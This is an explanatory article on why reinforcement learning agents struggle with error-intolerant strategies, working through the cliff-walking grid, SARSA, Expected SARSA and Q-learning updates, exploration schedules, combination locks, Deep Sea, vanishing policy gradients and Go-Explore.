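# Cliff walking and long-horizon credit assignment: why reinforcement learners struggle with strategies that allow no mistakes

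## The cliff-walking task and the question it raises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. It has to work out which actions were right from the rewards alone, which is hard when a strategy succeeds only if every step in a long sequence is correct. Agents often avoid such strategies, never find them, or carry them out correctly nearly every time but occasionally make a mistake. Researchers have several explanations for this, and the smallest well-known task for comparing them is cliff walking, Example 6.6 in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*.

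### The grid

Cliff walking takes place on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom-right corner, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right. The ten cells between the two corners are the cliff. Every ordinary move earns a reward of -1. A move into the cliff earns -100 and returns the agent to the start. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the version in a widely used open-source library of practice environments, only reaching the goal ends the attempt.

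The shortest route goes up one cell, right eleven cells along the row directly above the cliff, and down one cell, for 13 steps and a total of -13. *QnRL* (2026), a paper on quantum methods for reinforcement learning, also gives -13 as the best possible score. A more cautious agent can go up three cells to the top row, right eleven, and down three, for 17 steps and a total of -17. The cautious route therefore scores four points less per crossing, while a fall loses 100 points plus one for each step the agent has to repeat. An agent that steps off the edge on its seventh move and then walks the whole short route finishes with -119. One fall in 25 crossings cancels everything the short route saves.

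Later versions of the task change the rules, sometimes in ways that affect what an experiment on it can show. In the textbook version, an agent that falls receives a large penalty but can still reach the goal. It loses that chance in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), where a fall ends the attempt. The 2024 paper also gives a reward of +100 for reaching the goal. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts entering the cliff as failure and adds a trap region that drags the agent downward whatever it does. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) keeps the return to the start but lowers the penalty to 50 and puts ice on six cells near the cliff, which often makes the detour through the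 upper rows the better choice.

### The basic terms

One complete attempt, from start to finish, is an episode. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each cell is its policy: "up from the start, right along the edge, down at the last column" is one policy, and the top-row route is another. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many tasks discount later rewards, which means multiplying each one by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

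G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The textbook cliff has no discounting (γ = 1), so a reward counts in full however many steps away it is. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* uses a discount factor of 0.95, and Forbes and colleagues use 0.99. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value at 0.99 and about 0.6% at 0.95.

The value of a cell is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. For an agent that walks the edge without error, the start has a value of -13 and the cell above the goal has a value of -1. Actions also have values, called Q-values. From the start, going up has a Q-value of -13. Going right has a Q-value of -113, because the agent receives a reward of -100, returns to the start and still has 13 steps to walk. An agent with accurate Q-values can take the action with the highest Q-value in each cell, without a map or a plan. At first, its Q-values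 are arbitrary guesses. Common learning methods move each guess toward the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next cell, so information about the goal spreads backward through the grid over many episodes.

An agent that always took its best-rated action might never discover a better one. The usual remedy is to have it act at random some of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent does this with a fixed probability, epsilon, called the exploration rate. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and four possible actions, an agent moving along the cliff edge will randomly step off about once in forty moves, however well it has learned the grid.

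Learning methods differ in whether they account for these random steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls a method on-policy if it evaluates and improves the same policy that generates its data, and off-policy if it learns about one policy from data that another policy generates. SARSA, the best-known on-policy algorithm, and Q-learning, the best-known off-policy one, learn different routes across the cliff grid.

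The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, or the number of steps over which an action's consequences matter. Some designers limit the length of an episode. In *Opportunistic Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, a cliff-walking episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or time runs out.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the problem of learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. Credit is easy to assign for a fall from the cliff, because the -100 arrives on the move that caused it. A slow crossing is a little harder to diagnose, because an agent that takes 19 steps receives the same reward of -1 for each, including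 the six it wasted.

### What larger tasks add

A table of 148 numbers can hold everything an agent needs to know about the cliff, with one number for each of the four actions in each of the 37 cells where it can stand. The board game Go has far more positions than any table could hold. For tasks of that size, researchers use a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that maps a situation to a probability for each action or to an estimate of value. Pignatelli and colleagues write such a policy as π(a|s,θ), the probability of action a in situation s given the parameters θ. Because all positions share the same parameters, a network can give a sensible answer for a position that wasn't in its training. But the sharing also means that correcting the network's answer for one position shifts its answers for others, which doesn't happen when one entry in a table is corrected.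 Rawat notes that reinforcement learning algorithms lack global convergence guarantees when they don't use tables.

A board game also needs an opponent. In self-play, the program learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. This requires no human games or human teacher. The program therefore gets most of its experience in positions that two copies of itself tend to reach.

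Finally, a program given the rules of a game can look ahead before it moves. It tries a move in its own model of the game, then a reply, then another move, and builds a branching tree of continuations. Visits are the number of positions it examines for one move. These trees grow quickly. Even on the cliff, four actions over 13 steps make 4¹³ sequences, about 67 million, and exactly one of them ends at the goal. Go has 361 possible first moves, so a program can examine only a tiny part of the tree and uses its network to choose which part.

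### Length, delay and unrecoverable errors

"Long-horizon" is too coarse a label for all the hard cases, as an experiment by Forbes and colleagues shows. On the 12-column grid, a plain Q-learning agent found the shortest route along the edge. They then stretched the grid to 50 columns, which makes the shortest route 51 steps, and raised the training from 4,000 episodes to 10,000. None of the three agents they tested, two of which received extra reward for exploring, settled on a stable route in the time allowed. Their average returns stayed below -100, which suggests that the agents wandered for a while and then fell.

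The stretched grid is longer than the original, the +100 at the goal is much further from the first steps, and there are 48 cliff cells that end the episode instead of ten. Because the experiment changed all three things at once, we can't tell from it which of them hurt performance.

A task can have one of these three properties without the others. Suppose an agent walks a corridor of a thousand cells, gaining a point for every step forward and losing a point for every step back. This task is long but has neither of the other two properties. The agent learns at once whether a step was right, and it can undo a wrong step with the next one.

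DoorKey, another small grid environment that Forbes and colleagues used, is a fairly short task with a late reward. The agent must pick up a key, carry it to a door, unlock the door and walk to the goal. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything before that, including picking up the key. A wrong turn wastes time but does no lasting harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with no exploration bonus learned to finish in about 36 steps on average. With 0.995, it was still taking about 635 steps at the end of training, close to the cap of 640. So an agent can fail badly even when a task can be done in a few dozen steps and no single mistake is fatal.

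The 12-column cliff in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* is an example of an unrecoverable error without the other two properties. The route is short and the penalty is immediate, but after a fall the episode is over. Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes in it, is similar. In the version in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023), stepping into a hole costs 1 and ends the episode on the spot. (It is a less pure case, since the agent slips sideways on two moves out of three and earns its only positive reward at the far corner.)

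Even a short task can combine delayed reward with unrecoverable error. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate credit with a small diagram in which the agent's first action alone decides whether it will reach the reward. The reward arrives only after several later actions that don't affect the outcome.

Go has all three properties. A game often runs past two hundred moves, a program that learns only from the final result gets no feedback until the game ends, and some mistakes lose the game against any opponent who responds correctly.

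A mistake is harder to learn from when the penalty comes long after it. In the cliff-walking task, the agent is penalized as soon as it steps off the edge. A few falls teach it that the step is bad, and the remaining difficulty is following the route without a random slip. In Go, a player can leave a group of stones one move short of safety and lose it a hundred moves later. Most of the moves in between may be good, and the learner sees only a single loss at the end. It could repeat the same mistake over thousands of games, because nothing soon after the mistake looks wrong.

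### Five explanations and an opposing view

Why, then, do reinforcement learners struggle with strategies that allow no mistakes? There are five main explanations.

1. The learner allows for its own mistakes: if it sometimes acts at random and counts this in its values, a longer route on which a slip costs little really is the better one for it.
2. The learner never finds the winning sequence, because random exploration hardly ever produces a long run of exactly right actions, and an agent cannot learn from a reward it has never received.
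3. The learner reaches the result but cannot trace it to the move that caused it, since many other moves came in between.
4. Self-play leaves some kinds of position unvisited, so the program has little or no experience of them when an unfamiliar opponent brings them about.
5. The network learns approximate patterns where the position calls for an exact rule, such as a precise count, and so it misjudges cases that look ordinary but turn on a detail.

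The opposing view is that length alone does not make a task hard, and that agents can learn very long tasks given suitable feedback and training.

The five explanations concern different parts of the process (what the agent optimises, what it tries, what it infers from the result, which positions it encounters and what its network can represent), so all of them can be true, and several could apply to the same program. For example, a Go program might have correctly traced every loss in training to its cause but never have encountered the kind of position it now faces. The opposing view conflicts with these explanations only where they treat the number of steps as the cause of the difficulty, rather than as something that tends to accompany it.

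## First explanation: the learner allows for its own mistakes

An agent that makes one move in ten at random does better by staying away from a cliff edge. If it walks along the edge often enough, it will step off, and the penalty for one fall equals the penalty for fifty detours of two steps each. On this explanation, a learner that settles on the longer route has solved its problem correctly, so avoiding strategies that allow no mistakes isn't a failure of learning.

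*On-Policy Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, argues for on-policy learning on the practical ground that ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous when some actions bring large negative rewards. A single term in the update rule determines whether a learner accounts for the reward lost through its own exploration.

### Three update rules

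Suppose an agent in cell s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in cell s′. SARSA, Expected SARSA and Q-learning all move the old estimate Q(s,a) part of the way toward a target. The learning rate α sets how far. SARSA uses this rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here a′ is the action the agent really takes next, whether it chose that action for its value or at random. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) Expected SARSA replaces the single next action with an average over all of them, weighted by the probability π(a′|s′) that the policy takes each one:

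Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ Σ π(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent goes on to do:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Suppose an agent in the row directly above the cliff moves right from the sixth of the twelve columns into the seventh, and its Q-values are already exactly right for an agent that never slips. In the seventh column, going right is worth -6, because six steps remain. Going up or left is worth -8, and going down is worth -113, the same as stepping off the cliff from the start. The move the agent just made has a Q-value of -7. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the agent will next go right with probability 92.5% and in each of the other directions with probability 2.5%. The learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

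The Q-learning target is -1 + (-6) = -7, so the estimate stays at -7. It would stay there even if the agent fell from the seventh column a hundred times, because the maximum leaves out the -113.

The Expected SARSA target is

-1 + 0.925(-6) + 0.025(-8) + 0.025(-8) + 0.025(-113) = -9.775

and the estimate drops from -7 to about -8.4.

With SARSA, the new estimate depends on the agent's next action. If it goes right, the estimate stays at -7. If it goes up or left, the estimate becomes -8. If it steps off the cliff, the target is -114 and the estimate drops to -60.5. SARSA's targets average the same -9.775, but the estimate moves toward that value through many small changes and a rare large one.

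These changes spread backward. When the estimate for the sixth column falls, the estimate for the fifth falls after it, and the risk of slipping at each cell along the edge takes off nearly three more points. In the upper rows, a random step down only leads to another safe cell, so the values there fall much less. Eventually the estimate for going up is higher than the estimate for going right, and a SARSA agent leaves the edge. A Q-learning agent keeps walking along the edge because it estimates values for an agent that never slips. Its random moves keep pushing it off.

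### What the learning curves show

Sutton and Barto's textbook compares SARSA and Q-learning on the cliff over 500 episodes, with an exploration rate of 0.1 for both. After poor early scores, SARSA settles at roughly -25 per episode and Q-learning at roughly -50. Q-learning's values are better in one sense, because they describe the shortest route, but it collects less reward.

More training doesn't close the gap. In the textbook's comparison over 100,000 episodes, still with an exploration rate of 0.1, SARSA with a small learning rate and Expected SARSA both stay well ahead of Q-learning, and Expected SARSA does best. Expected SARSA can use a learning rate of 1 without harm because every move on this grid has a certain outcome and its updates average over the agent's random choices. SARSA still has occasional plunges, so it does well in the long run only at a small learning rate, which makes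 it slow at the start.

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, shows the same difference on a slightly different grid, where the goal is worth +50 and a fall ends the episode. With an exploration rate of 0.3, the Q-learning agent's highest-rated moves follow the row right above the cliff, while those of the SARSA agent keep a safe distance from it. Jensen also trained Q-learning agents ten times each with exploration rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The more an agent explored, the less reward it collected. This grid has only one rewarding cell, so an agent gains little by exploring. On a second grid, with a small reward and a larger one elsewhere, some exploration could help the agent find the larger one.

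A learner that allows for its own mistakes still loses reward when it makes them. Li, Peng and Zhu (2020), in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, ran Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA on the standard cliff for 2,000 episodes and averaged the results over 200 runs. Expected SARSA with an exploration rate of 0.1 was among the best methods at the end. With an exploration rate of 0.5, it did worse than SARSA did at 0.1. An agent that acts at random half the time makes many mistakes on any route, and accurate values can only help it choose the least bad route.

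### When the edge is worth the risk

The longer the cliff edge, the less likely an exploring agent is to cross it without falling. With an exploration rate of ε and four actions, the agent steps off the cliff from each edge cell with probability ε/4. At ε = 0.1, that is 2.5% per cell. It passes ten such cells safely with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, and a hundred with probability 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. If it has to start again after each fall, it falls on average about 0.3 times per successful crossing of ten cells and between 11 and 12 times per successful crossing of a hundred.

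Ignoring the walk back after a fall, the expected penalty for walking the edge is about

10 × ε/4 × 100 = 250ε

A path one row higher takes two more steps. To fall from it, the agent has to slip down onto the edge row and then slip again before it climbs back, which is rare enough at low exploration rates to ignore at first. The edge is therefore the better route only when 250ε is less than 2, which means an exploration rate below 0.008. Below that rate, the agent steps off the cliff fewer than 2 times in every 1,000 edge cells it passes. Counting the walk back after a fall raises the expected loss on the edge route to about 266ε and lowers the threshold to about 0.0075.

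The table gives the approximate number of points lost on each route, counting the planned steps and the 100-point penalties for falls from the ten columns above the cliff.

| Route | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge row, 13 steps | 38 | 15.5 | 13.3 |
| One row higher, 15 steps | 15.6 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Top row, 17 steps | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

At the textbook's exploration rate, the route along the edge incurs more than twice the penalty of either alternative. Even at a rate of 0.01, where the agent falls only once in every 400 steps along the edge, that route is slightly worse than the one a row above. A learner that allows for its own mistakes would choose the edge, which is the best route for a perfect agent, only if it made mistakes very rarely.

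Moving up a row adds two steps however long the cliff is, but the risk of falling from the edge grows with every cell. For a cliff of n cells, the threshold is an exploration rate of about 0.08/n. On the stretched grid that Forbes and colleagues used, with 48 cliff cells, that would be about 0.0017 if the penalty were still 100 and a fall still sent the agent back to the start. At 100 cells it would be 0.0008. So an agent with a fixed error rate can be right to take the edge on a short cliff and right to avoid it on a long one, even though each step is no harder.

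The result also depends on a safe route being available that is not much longer than the one along the edge. If the only route to the goal ran along the edge, SARSA would learn lower values for it but would have no better route to choose.

### Caution without on-policy learning

An agent can also learn to avoid the edge without measuring its own exploration. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced G-learning, an off-policy method that begins by valuing each cell as if later actions were random and gradually comes to value it as Q-learning does. The method works with costs instead of rewards. In place of the lowest cost among the next actions, its target uses a soft minimum:

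c + γ × (-1/β) log Σ ρ(a′|s′) exp(-βG(s′,a′))

Here c is the cost of the move just made, G is the method's counterpart of a Q-value, and ρ is a simple starting policy, which in these experiments gives every action the same probability. β controls how far the learner departs from ρ. The formula becomes a plain average over the four actions as β approaches zero, and the minimum as β grows without limit, which turns G-learning into Q-learning.

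In the earlier example, the next actions cost 6, 8, 8 and 113, which average 33.75. With β near zero, the target cost for moving right along the edge is therefore 34.75, compared with 7 in Q-learning. To give the edge a low estimated cost, the learner has to rule out the downward move in every cell, and G-learning penalizes departing that far from the starting policy. Random moves do little damage far from the cliff, so the learner has little to rule out there.

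Fox and colleagues tested this on a cliff where the penalty was 1 for each step and 5 for a fall. The agent returned to the start after either a fall or a success. The exploration rate was 0.1 and the discount factor 0.95, and they averaged 100 runs of 250,000 steps. Q-learning soon had a rough estimate of the optimal values, walked along the edge and kept falling. Expected SARSA quickly learned to avoid the cliff. G-learning avoided it even better and approached the correct values faster than the other two. The comparison is somewhat biased towards G-learning, because they first tried several schedules for raising β and kept the one with the lowest penalty.

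G-learning's caution is temporary. As β rises, its values approach those of Q-learning, and the edge becomes attractive again. SARSA with a fixed exploration rate stays cautious for as long as it keeps making random moves. Still, the experiment shows that the detour can appear in any method, on-policy or off-policy, whose values near the cliff include some chance of a bad next move.

SARSA, Expected SARSA and G-learning all avoid the edge because it looks worse on average. A risk-averse learner avoids it even when the averages are equal. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, built such a learner on second-order stochastic dominance, a way of comparing whole distributions of returns. For a return X and any threshold η, it measures the average shortfall

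F₂(η) = E[max(η − X, 0)]

One policy dominates another if its average shortfall is no larger than the other's at any threshold. Between two policies with the same mean, this criterion favours the one whose bad outcomes are milder or rarer.

Cen and colleagues' version of the cliff gives +1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling, and either ends the episode. With a fixed probability, the environment sends the agent in a random direction, whatever action it chose. They set this probability and the discount factor so that the short, risky route and the long, safe one had similar expected returns. They compared their risk-averse learner with REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy to raise its average return. The two had almost the same average return (0.484 for the risk-averse learner and 0.479 for REINFORCE), but REINFORCE fell more often.

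Because the averages were nearly tied, the difference in falls reflects a preference for safety rather than a better estimate of the odds. The experiment doesn't show how much average return a learner with this preference would give up when the risky route is clearly better. On the textbook cliff, it would still have some reason to stay off the edge at exploration rates below 0.008, where SARSA no longer has one.

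### Does the effect vanish when exploration stops?

Designers can reduce random exploration during training. If the detour is only a response to random moves, it should disappear along with them, and in theory it does. SARSA converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every cell indefinitely while its policy approaches the greedy one, which always takes the best-rated action. Rawat gives the standard name for this condition, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". An exploration rate of 1/t, where t counts the steps or visits so far, is one way to meet it. The learning rates must also shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. If the exploration rate stays fixed, SARSA converges to the values of the epsilon-greedy policy, and at a rate of 0.1 those values continue to favour the detour however long training lasts.

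Q-learning converges to the optimal values even if exploration never fades, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates meet the standard conditions. The drawback, as *Temporal Second Difference Traces* (2011) describes it, is that the agent may choose actions that are too risky for the way it explores, because its values leave out the effect of exploration.

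*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) supports the objection with an experiment that compares Q-learning and several variants on the cliff. Each algorithm was run with the exploration rate fixed at 0.1 and with a rate of 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to cell s. Every algorithm collected more reward with the falling rate, and the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared. Much of the difference between learners on the cliff therefore comes from keeping the exploration rate fixed.

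Convergence can take a long time, though. Under the 1/√n(s) schedule, the exploration rate in a cell falls below 0.008 only after 15,625 visits, compared with 125 under a 1/n(s) schedule. Once a SARSA agent has moved to the upper rows, it rarely visits the edge cells, so their exploration rates hardly fall.

Fox and colleagues note that designers commonly keep the exploration rate fixed so that the agent continues exploring. Slips can also come from the environment. In the task that Cen and colleagues used, the random moves are part of the environment, so no training schedule removes them. Even Q-learning would account for these slips, since they affect where its actions lead, and the optimal policy itself might take the detour.

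The harder cases are agents that sample their actions from a set of probabilities and agents that approximate their values with a neural network. Both can keep making mistakes after training. But sampling can be fairly safe, because the probabilities can depend on the values. Jensen describes the softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). With β = 1 and the Q-values from the earlier example, the agent moves up or left about 21% of the time. This slows its progress along the edge, but its chance of stepping off is only around 10⁻⁴⁷. An epsilon-greedy agent falls because it chooses its random moves without regard to their values.

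That protection fails when the values are wrong. Fox and colleagues point out that approximating Q-values adds noise, even in a task with no other randomness. Methods that take the highest of several noisy estimates then tend to pick one that is too high. Errors do the most harm when they are about as large as the gap between the best action and a worse one. If the gap is much larger, the agent can still tell the two apart, and if it is much smaller, choosing the worse one loses little reward. On the cliff, the gap between going right and stepping off is 107 points, so an agent would need a very bad estimate to confuse them. But updates can also spread noise from cell to cell, which can make even a much worse action look best.

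An on-policy learner is partly protected against mistakes of this kind because it learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including those it takes because an estimate is wrong. In the related setting of learning from a fixed set of recorded data, *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024) states that the Q-learning update should give better policies in theory, but that SARSA can outperform it in practice. On-policy learning protects only against mistakes that occur in training, in situations the agent visits often enough to learn their consequences.

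Researchers can test whether an agent's own random moves cause its failures by switching them off. Jensen notes that researchers often train a Q-learning agent with random exploration and then evaluate it without any. On the textbook cliff, such an agent walks the edge and scores -13, so the random moves were its only problem. A SARSA agent trained at a fixed exploration rate of 0.1 still takes the detour when the random moves stop, because the values it learned take those moves into account. It needs further training at a lower rate to find the edge. If an agent still makes fatal mistakes when it always takes its best-rated action in an environment without random slips, allowing for its own exploration can't explain them, and its learned values must be wrong.

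## Second explanation: the winning sequence is never found

An agent can't compare a risky route with a safe one until it has reached the goal. On the cliff grid, it gets there early because it can undo most wrong moves and, if its values all start at zero, it tends to try new actions. Every move loses a point, so an action it has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't. Many tasks that allow no mistakes offer neither advantage. If the only reward comes after a long sequence of right actions, the agent has to produce the whole sequence by chance before it can learn anything.

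### The combination lock

The standard example is an imaginary lock. At each step, one action moves the agent on and any other sends it back to the start. The only reward is for opening the lock. With two actions and 20 steps, an agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about once in a million attempts. Half of the attempts end on the first move and another quarter on the second, so the agent gets hardly any practice at the later steps. Only one attempt in 1,024 gets past the tenth. Each extra step doubles the wait, and a lock of 50 steps takes about 10¹⁵ attempts.

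Epsilon-greedy exploration is no better. Until the lock opens, every reward is zero, so the Q-values don't favor either action, and an agent that breaks ties at random acts at random. If the right actions instead carry a small penalty, the agent learns to prefer the wrong ones. At an exploration rate of 0.1, it then takes the right action 5% of the time, and its chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about 10⁻²⁶. A higher exploration rate raises that chance to at most one in a million, but it worsens the problem described in the previous section. Even at a rate of 0.1, an agent that knew the whole sequence would open the lock in only 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰).

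A learner that keeps track of what it has tried needs very few attempts. It can repeat the moves it knows are right and try either action at the first unfamiliar step. If the lock resets, the other action is right. The learner therefore fails at most once at each step, and it opens the lock by the 21st attempt, after at most 230 moves. Random play needs about 2.1 million moves on average. For a lock with n steps and A actions, the systematic learner needs at most n(A − 1) + 1 attempts, which grows in proportion to the length, while random play needs about Aⁿ.

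This learner exploits the simple structure of the lock, but general algorithms can do something similar. R-MAX, for example, treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, and plans a route to it. The planning matters because the untried action may be many steps away, with no reward or new information along the way. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls this deep exploration, and credits Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh with recognising in 2002 that learning in polynomial time depends on it.

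### Deep Sea

Osband and colleagues also designed a harder variant of the lock, called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N × N grid. With every move it drops one row and goes either left or right, so an episode lasts N moves. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating a single action. A chest in the bottom-right corner holds either treasure, worth +1, or a bomb, worth -1. To open it, the agent has to go right on every move, and a single move left puts it out of reach for the rest of the episode.

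Each move right along this route carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moving left carries no penalty. The penalties for the whole route total only 0.01, so an agent that finds treasure still earns 0.99. But until the agent opens the chest, these penalties are its only feedback, and they favour going left.

The table applies Osband and colleagues' analysis of several ways of exploring to two grid sizes.

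| Way of exploring | What the agent does | Expected episodes, N = 20 | Expected episodes, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure exploitation | Takes the action that looks best so far | Never learns | Never learns |
| Myopic | Also tries actions that reveal something at once | Never learns | Never learns |
| Dithering | Takes the best-rated action with random deviations | About a million | About 10¹⁵ |
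| Optimistic | Assumes there is treasure until it sees otherwise | At most 20 | At most 50 |
| Randomized | Draws a plausible set of values before each episode and follows it throughout | At most 40 | At most 100 |

Myopic exploration fails because the agent soon learns which action moves it left and which moves it right in the first cell. After that, going right from that cell incurs a penalty and reveals nothing new. The randomized agent does better because it keeps one guess for a whole episode. In about half of its episodes, it guesses that there is treasure and goes right wherever it has learned which action moves it right. An epsilon-greedy agent chooses randomly at every step, so it rarely deviates in the same direction for long.

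In experiments by Osband and colleagues, the randomized method learned grids with N = 50 in far fewer episodes than dithering would need just to reach the chest. Its learning time grew roughly with the square of N. The agent had some help because it computed values as weighted sums of features, which they had constructed so that some choice of weights gave the correct values. The method still worked when they added a moderate amount of noise to the features.

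A polynomial guarantee can still be useless in practice. *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2021) compares three algorithms with such guarantees on Deep Sea. None of them learned anything with the exploration bonuses the theory prescribes, even at N = 5, where random play reaches the chest once in 32 attempts. The reported experiments use bonuses 70,000 times smaller.

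### Deep exploration with a neural network

A neural network that has seen only zero rewards tends to predict zero everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited, so the agent has no reason to go there. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by training 20 networks side by side. They paired each with a second network, whose random parameters never change, and added the two outputs together. Training makes the 20 sums agree in familiar cells, but they still differ in unfamiliar ones, where a few will be high by chance. The agent picks one of the 20 at random before each episode and follows it to the end.

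On Deep Sea grids from N = 5 to N = 60, the learning time of the ensemble with fixed random networks grew roughly with the cube of N. The same ensemble without the fixed networks beat epsilon-greedy exploration but failed on the larger grids. In a second task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright, with a cost for moving the cart and no reward until the pole is balanced. Only the version with fixed random networks ever earned a positive reward.

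Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, gets a similar effect from a single network by training it partly on made-up moves. Before each episode, the method generates 50 of these, each with a random cell, action and next cell, and a random reward between 0 and 1. It trains the network on a mixture of these and real moves, and the made-up rewards make unvisited cells look attractive. It then freezes the network and takes the best-rated action throughout the episode.

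The real moves gradually come to outweigh the fictitious ones, but each counts only to the extent that the network failed to predict it. If they all counted equally, the thousands of unrewarded moves from early episodes would soon dominate, and the agent would stop exploring before it had found any reward.

Vashishtha ran each method ten times on Deep Sea with N = 20 and treasure in the chest, for 10,000 episodes per run. Every network had one hidden layer of 20 units. A standard deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network, never found the treasure, as expected, since purely random play would find it in only about 1% of runs of that length. The ensemble with fixed random networks learned the task in 5,210 episodes on average. The new method first reached the treasure after 397 episodes on average and settled on the best policy after 602. Without the fictitious moves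 it failed in all ten runs, so the exploration seems to come from them. With a larger network, the full method solved N = 50 in an average of 1,925 episodes over six runs.

The comparison with the ensemble is less clean because only the new method's network used layer normalization, a technique that stabilizes training. The fictitious moves also require a list of all the cells and the size of the largest reward, and the designer of a bigger task may have neither.

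### Vanishing policy gradients

Many programs learn a policy directly instead of learning values. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in whichever direction raises the expected return. On the combination lock, let pᵢ be the probability that the policy takes the right action at step i. With a reward of 1 for opening the lock, the expected return of an attempt is

J = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

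and its derivative with respect to any one probability is the product of all the others. With 20 steps and every probability at 1/2, the derivative is (1/2)¹⁹, or about two in a million. Improving a single step hardly changes the return, because the agent will almost certainly fail at another one. If every probability were already 0.9, the derivative would be 0.135, about 70,000 times larger. Progress is therefore extremely slow at first and fast once the policy is nearly right.

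Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a general version of this for a chain of H + 2 states. Each state has four actions, only one of which leads on towards the reward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, then on a long enough chain the size of the gradient is at most

(1/3)^(H/4)

For H = 600, the bound is below 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy is far from optimal. Several higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the return have the same problem.

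The theorem concerns exact gradients. A real agent has to estimate the gradient from its own attempts, and if none of them reaches the reward, the estimate is zero. The estimate would also be near zero if the agent's policy were nearly perfect.

Other methods can learn the same chain. Agarwal and colleagues point out that R-MAX and similar algorithms need only a polynomial number of samples. *MADE* (2021) reports that, in an experiment on the chain, a policy gradient method with a bonus for visiting little-explored regions quickly found the best policy. The method appeared to do better than versions that only rewarded the policy for staying random.

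Changing where the episodes start can help too. Agarwal and colleagues show that a simple policy gradient method needs only polynomially many updates if the starting states adequately cover the states that the best policy visits. An agent that starts some attempts at the last step of the lock soon learns that step, which makes the one before it easier to learn. But good coverage doesn't guarantee fast learning for softmax policies. Agarwal and colleagues prove only that the method eventually converges to the best policy in that case, and *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves that this can take exponentially many updates.

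### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

For years, the best-known hard case in practice was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a series of rooms, collects keys and avoids fatal falls and enemies. Even in perfect play, hundreds of moves can separate one reward from the next, and many early deep learning programs scored almost nothing. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports a score of 100 for Bootstrapped DQN, the ensemble without fixed random networks, and 2,500 for a later method that was close to the best of its time.

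Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blamed two failures for agents not finding the winning sequence. In detachment, the algorithm loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for novelty might explore part of a corridor, wander off, and have no reason to come back, because it has already used up the bonus on the way to the unexplored part. In derailment, the agent would benefit from returning to an area, but its exploratory moves take it off the route, just as they push a Q-learning agent off the cliff.

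Their method, Go-Explore, prevents detachment by keeping an archive of the states it has reached. It repeatedly picks a state from the archive, returns to it, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new states it finds. A game has too many states to store individually, so the method shrinks each screen to a coarse image and groups screens whose coarse images match into one cell. For each cell, it keeps the best sequence of moves found so far for reaching it.

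Go-Explore prevents derailment by reloading a saved state of the game instead of replaying the moves that led to it, so the agent can't make a mistake on the way back. On the combination lock, an agent that saved its position after each correct move and always resumed from the furthest one would need about two tries per step, or about 40 moves in all.

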